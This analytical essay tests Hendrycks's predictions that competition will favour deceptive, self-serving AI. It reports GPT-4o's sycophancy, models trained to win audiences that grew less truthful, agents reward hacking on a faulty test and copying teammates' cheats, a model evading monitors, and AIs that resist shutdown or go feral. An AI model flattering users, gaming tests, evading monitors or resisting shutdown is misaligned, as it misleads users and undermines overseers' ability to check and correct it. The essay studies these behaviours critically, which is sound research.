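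AI also helps defenders, a possibility the Overview allowed for. More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, according to Clubic. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year.

But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If that share holds while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited will double too.

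The claim that AI would make cyberattacks more numerous and destructive has **partly held**. Rivalry between developers contributed indirectly by making capable open models cheap and easy to get. But criminals would want to use AI for fraud and theft even if countries weren't racing.

Attacks by AI agents can be hard to trace, even for the people running the agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. If a government's agents broke into another country's power grid, officials in that government might sincerely deny it, and the other country might not believe them.

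Accidents can also look like attacks. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within days of one another, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. An automatic system that mistook such failures for an attack could have retaliated before anyone investigated.

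The prediction that hidden attackers will cause countries to retaliate against the wrong party is **untested**. It will also be hard to test, because a government that hit the wrong target might never find out, and would have little reason to admit it if it did.

### Would such weapons make wars likelier?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders hesitate to send soldiers to war because voters turn against a war as casualties rise. Autonomous weapons would spare the attacker many of those casualties. Remotely piloted drones already spare some, but each needs an operator and its signal can be jammed, which limits how many a country can send.

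The first part of this argument is plausible. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the crew of two, according to CSIS. A country that will do this for two people has a strong incentive to send machines instead. But fear of losses didn't stop the United States from sending crewed aircraft over Iran, or Russia from invading Ukraine with a large army in 2022, so these cases don't show how many more wars there would be without that fear.

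Weapons without crews may even make war easier to avoid. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that the expected deaths were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He would have found it harder to call off the strike if Iran had killed a pilot.

Autonomous weapons could also deter invasions, since large countries might be less likely to attack a small one that could defend itself with cheap drones. Whether these weapons favour the attacker or the defender could matter more than how many soldiers they save.

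The Overview also warns that rapid automation makes it harder to judge who would win a war, which could lead a country into one it should have avoided. Ukraine provides some support for this, because a rival that judged military strength by budgets would have missed its advantage in sharing data. Ukraine's Delta system grew out of a digital map that volunteers began in 2016, while the much richer United States still struggles to share data among several overlapping systems.

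The claim that autonomous weapons make war more likely is **untested**. Few countries can yet fight a war without risking many of their own people, so no leader has clearly faced the choice that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

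## Has competition favoured deceptive or self-serving AI?

Competition may change AI systems as well as the people who build and use them. Hendrycks predicted that the most successful AIs would tend to deceive people, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off, even if no developer wanted this. Checking whether AIs flatter, deceive, cheat or resist removal is a fairer test of this prediction than checking whether they meet his broad definition of selfishness.

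### When natural selection applies

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all of them.

- **Variation**: individuals differ. AI agents can differ in their goals, their knowledge and how well they plan.
- **Retention**: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt old models, and they reuse designs and data even when they train a new model from scratch. Imitating another AI's behaviour also counts.
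- **Different rates of spread**: some variants leave more copies than others. Customers choose one product over another, and rivals imitate the winner.

This kind of selection doesn't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better products. Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a competitor.

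Hendrycks argues that competition should spread AIs that only appear useful as well as those that are. He also imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other deeply tied into a company's daily work. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second lasts longer, although nobody designed it to protect itself.

The claim that AI development meets the three conditions **held**. Companies sell models that differ, buyers choose between them, and developers copy successful ideas from rivals, as they did with reasoning models. But the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own list of things that evolve includes harmless ones, such as musical genres and car designs. Meeting the conditions means that selection can act on AI, but doesn't establish how strongly or in which direction.

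### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks relies on it but explains it only in words. Its usual form is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The table explains the symbols for a population of AI agents, some of which cut corners.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
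| z | The trait: 1 if an agent cuts corners, 0 if it doesn't |
| z̄ | The average of z, which is the share of agents that cut corners |
| Δz̄ | The change in that share from one round of copying to the next |
| w | The number of copies an agent leaves |
| w̄ | The average number of copies per agent |
| Cov(w, z) | The covariance of w and z, which is positive if corner-cutters leave more copies |
| Δz | The average difference in the trait between an agent's copies and the agent itself |
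| E(w × Δz) | The average of w × Δz, which gives more weight to agents with many copies |

The covariance part measures selection. The rest measures changes during copying, such as a developer fixing a fault in the next version.

In an invented example, half of all agents cut corners, and companies make an average of 1.2 copies of each corner-cutting agent and one copy of each careful agent. The average number of copies is 1.1, and the covariance between cutting corners and number of copies is 0.05 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). If every copy behaves like its original, the share of corner-cutters rises by 0.05 / 1.1, or about 0.045, from 50% to about 55%.

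Because this advantage compounds, after ten rounds there are about 6.2 corner-cutters for every careful agent (1.2 multiplied by itself ten times), or 86% of the total. But if someone catches and removes a fifth of the corner-cutters' copies each round, each corner-cutter leaves 0.96 copies (1.2 × 0.8), compared with one for each careful agent, and the careful agents' share grows.

| Rounds of copying | Share of corner-cutters if nobody catches them | Share if a fifth of their copies are removed |
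|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 49% |
| 5 | 71% | 45% |
| 10 | 86% | 40% |
| 20 | 97% | 31% |

The break-even point is catching one copy in six. Detection has to cancel out what the agents gain by cutting corners, which doesn't require catching every copy. If the advantage were 2 instead of 1.2, companies would have to catch half the copies.

Developers can also correct copies instead of removing them. If they corrected a tenth of the corner-cutters' copies, the copying part of the equation would be about −0.055. This would outweigh the 0.045 from selection, so the corner-cutters' share would fall to 49% after one round.

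The equation is true of any population, so it can't predict what will happen without real numbers. It partly answers Tyler Cowen's complaint that Hendrycks had no formal model, because it shows that he would need to measure how much misbehaviour helps an AI spread and how often people catch or correct it. Nobody has reliable figures on either for AI products.

A positive covariance is also not enough to show that competition favoured a trait. In a technical appendix, Hendrycks adds that the trait must itself help to cause the spread. If customers buy a model because it writes good code, and it also happens to flatter them, flattery will become more common even though it gave the model no advantage.

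### OpenAI's flattering update

One well-documented case comes from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The flattery was partly an accident of training. Developers train a model by scoring its answers with reward signals, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

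Most of OpenAI's tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for flattery. It released the update because of the users' reaction. This was selection in Hendrycks's sense, since OpenAI replaced the older version with a more flattering one because people preferred it.

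OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It also added tests for flattery and promised to block future launches over such behaviour, even when users liked the model.

This case shows that user approval can favour a harmful trait and that a developer can reverse it quickly. The flattery was unusually obvious, though, and a milder version might have lasted longer. OpenAI didn't mention rivals in its explanation. A company with no competitors would still want users to like its product, so the case is better evidence of selection than of competition.

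### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Hendrycks predicted that people would become emotionally dependent on charming AIs, and that proposals to destroy those AIs would then be more likely to "cause outrage". Something close to this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

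*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One user called it a "safe haven". But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a protest hashtag are likely to care more than most.

The protests continued. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts included practical complaints about how OpenAI managed the change, so not all of the opposition came from emotional dependence.

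OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that at perhaps 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because it was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

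The outrage therefore delayed the removal by about six months but didn't prevent it. Some users tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's API, the service that lets outside software use its models. OpenAI had not chosen this form of copying, but it still depended on the API. Wu reports that four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, leaving an older version available.

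OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, but the model's warmth persists in its successors. The company says that users' feedback about GPT-4o's style and warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This fits Hendrycks's idea that a trait can survive through imitation after the original has gone.

However, warmth is not deception, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering update to the model these users were defending. OpenAI was also partly selecting against the trait that users preferred. It had presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, and one member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would "die soon".

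### Training models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested more directly whether competing for approval makes models less honest. Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another AI model played 20 different customers, voters or readers, who chose the message they preferred from each pair.

The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. After training, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions, depending on the task. A separate AI model checked how often their messages contained harmful content.

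| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

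Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone. Most of the increases were small, and populist rhetoric, which was counted as harmful, isn't necessarily dishonest. Still, the results support the idea that rewarding a model for winning can make it less truthful.

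The results give weaker support to the idea that dishonesty itself helps models win. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning sales pitches, without audience comments, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the model won barely more than half its contests. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions from Llama before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This suggests that the simulated customers' preferences were a reasonable guide to real people's, but it doesn't show whether the false claims caused the preference.

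The simulated customers also judged only the words, so none of them could discover after buying the watch case that it wasn't silicone and ask for a refund. In the terms of the earlier example, detection was close to zero, which is the situation most favourable to Hendrycks's prediction.

### How cheating spreads among agents

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

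Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' work. The results in the table come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

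| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Approval mattered even when agents had no cheat to copy. Among agents working alone who read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 among agents on a team with an empty record and no such statement.

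Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, so removing it from the shared record might work better than labelling it.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the share of cheaters was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they did not.

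This behaviour did not last, although its spread looks like that of a trait through a population. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for those that had not). The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, so a trait that spreads quickly can also disappear quickly if it is not retained.

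The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. Buyers may still be able to find a model that resists such pressure.

Vaid's agents were teammates rather than competitors, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four fifths of the agents were copies of one model. The results show how a flawed check can let cheating spread among a company's many agents, but not that cheating models win customers.

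### Accident or selection?

In earlier accounts, AI becomes dangerous because training goes wrong. Hendrycks considers those accounts fragile because they depend on a particular fault, whereas the selection his theory describes continues as long as AIs differ and compete.

More of the cases documented so far are accidents than deliberate choices. OpenAI didn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, and developers don't want coding agents to fake their test results. Models learn such habits when a reward signal measures the wrong thing, a mistake that a developer with no rivals could also make.

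Selection happens when someone chooses between models and an unwanted trait helps one of them win. OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering update is the clearest example. El and Zou's training imitates this by keeping the messages that win. Training can also produce a trait by accident, and customers can then reward it.

Researchers could separate the effects of training and competition by comparing equally capable versions of a model that differ in honesty and seeing which ones customers keep using. A trait that appears in all the versions would point to training. A dishonest version that steadily gained users because of its dishonesty would be much better evidence for Hendrycks's argument.

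### Wild animals or domestic ones?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject what Hendrycks concludes from this. They think the crucial question is who controls reproduction. Wolves must look after themselves to survive in the wild. Dogs also evolve, but breeders decide which ones have puppies, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people wanted them to be.

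On this view, AI resembles dogs, which people bred for the traits they wanted. People decided which AI models to build, test and sell. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers can try to remove signs of deceit or a desire for power, and a model with those traits would then be less likely to have successors.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. They say he applies the idea to AI by using a broad meaning that includes selection by people, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical of selection in the narrower sense, where there is no breeder. Hendrycks says the difference has little theoretical importance in biology, but they reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will win.

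AI also develops differently from most living things, which makes the biological comparison less exact. Wild animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents, while AI companies borrow features from competitors as well as from their own earlier models, and engineers can make large changes at once. Rapid copying between companies could still spread a bad trait as easily as a good one.

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that breeders under competitive pressure have little real choice, and that most such choices are "a function of competition, not a function of what improves safety the most". A company may also depend too heavily on an AI to replace it easily.

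He also replies that an intelligent AI could hide its selfish traits from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that this is close to circular, since an AI would already need selfish aims to have a reason to hide them. For natural selection to explain the result, the selfishness would also have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

That objection is persuasive against selection as the only cause. But a hidden aim could first arise by accident in training, and tests that remove only the obvious cases would then favour models that hide it well. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk make this possibility harder to dismiss.

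Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs to fight, and that an army could deliberately select the deadliest AI. Developers may also unintentionally reward traits they don't want. OpenAI controlled which version of GPT-4o it released, but it relied on users' approval and chose one that flattered them.

### Do customers punish deception?

Competition can reward safety when customers care about it. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which became much safer while competing for passengers. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulation and better engineering also made flying safer. The Boeing crashes that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are an exception to this trend.

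Customers can punish an AI model in the same way if its deception hurts them and they notice. A company whose coding agent fakes a test result ends up with a program that doesn't work, and it can usually switch to another model. The developers in the SWE-chat study often corrected their agents, so they clearly noticed some problems.

Flattery is different because customers may enjoy it. The people who tested OpenAI's update liked it, while the company's staff had doubts. At least at first, customer approval was a misleading guide to the update's quality.

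Customers have even less reason to object when the harm falls on someone else. A shop may be happy with an AI that exaggerates its products, because it misleads the buyers, not the shop. El and Zou make this point about the sellers and campaigners in their study, who may escape the consequences of a falsehood unless a court holds them liable. Fines and refunds could change that by making honesty profitable.

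There is little direct evidence that a model has lost sales because it deceived people. Developers' choices are better evidence against Hendrycks. OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users, and GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than its predecessor in the company's hacking tests, though it could still sometimes evade monitors when told to.

The claim that developers are selecting AIs with increasingly selfish traits has **partly held**. User approval led OpenAI to release a more flattering model, and experiments show that rewarding success can increase deception. But models have not clearly become more selfish from one generation to the next, and it is unclear whether rivalry between companies caused the OpenAI release, which is the best real-world example.

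### If AI went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs could copy themselves without human control and had to compete for computers and money, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, like a farm animal that escapes and breeds in the wild. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry repeats that Darwinian selection can produce selfish and aggressive creatures in computers as well as in nature.

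Such AIs might not need to be smarter than people. Computer viruses already spread without being intelligent, though most don't evolve because their copies don't vary. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses later research suggesting that AI capable of evolving could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The outcome would still depend on what helped it spread and who controlled its copying.

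Open-weight models weaken that control because their developers can't recall them. But the people who download a model still choose what to do with it, so control is spread among many people rather than lost. Even the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not gain control over which models OpenAI would train next.

AI that designed its own successors would be harder to assess. Boudry and Friederich think a very intelligent AI would plan its development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would be a problem for Hendrycks's theory, but the AI's plans could still be bad for people.

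The claim that people would become a displaced, second-class species is **untested**. It assumes that AIs will control their own reproduction, or that competition will leave people no real choice about which AIs to copy. Developers can still withdraw a model that many people love, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.
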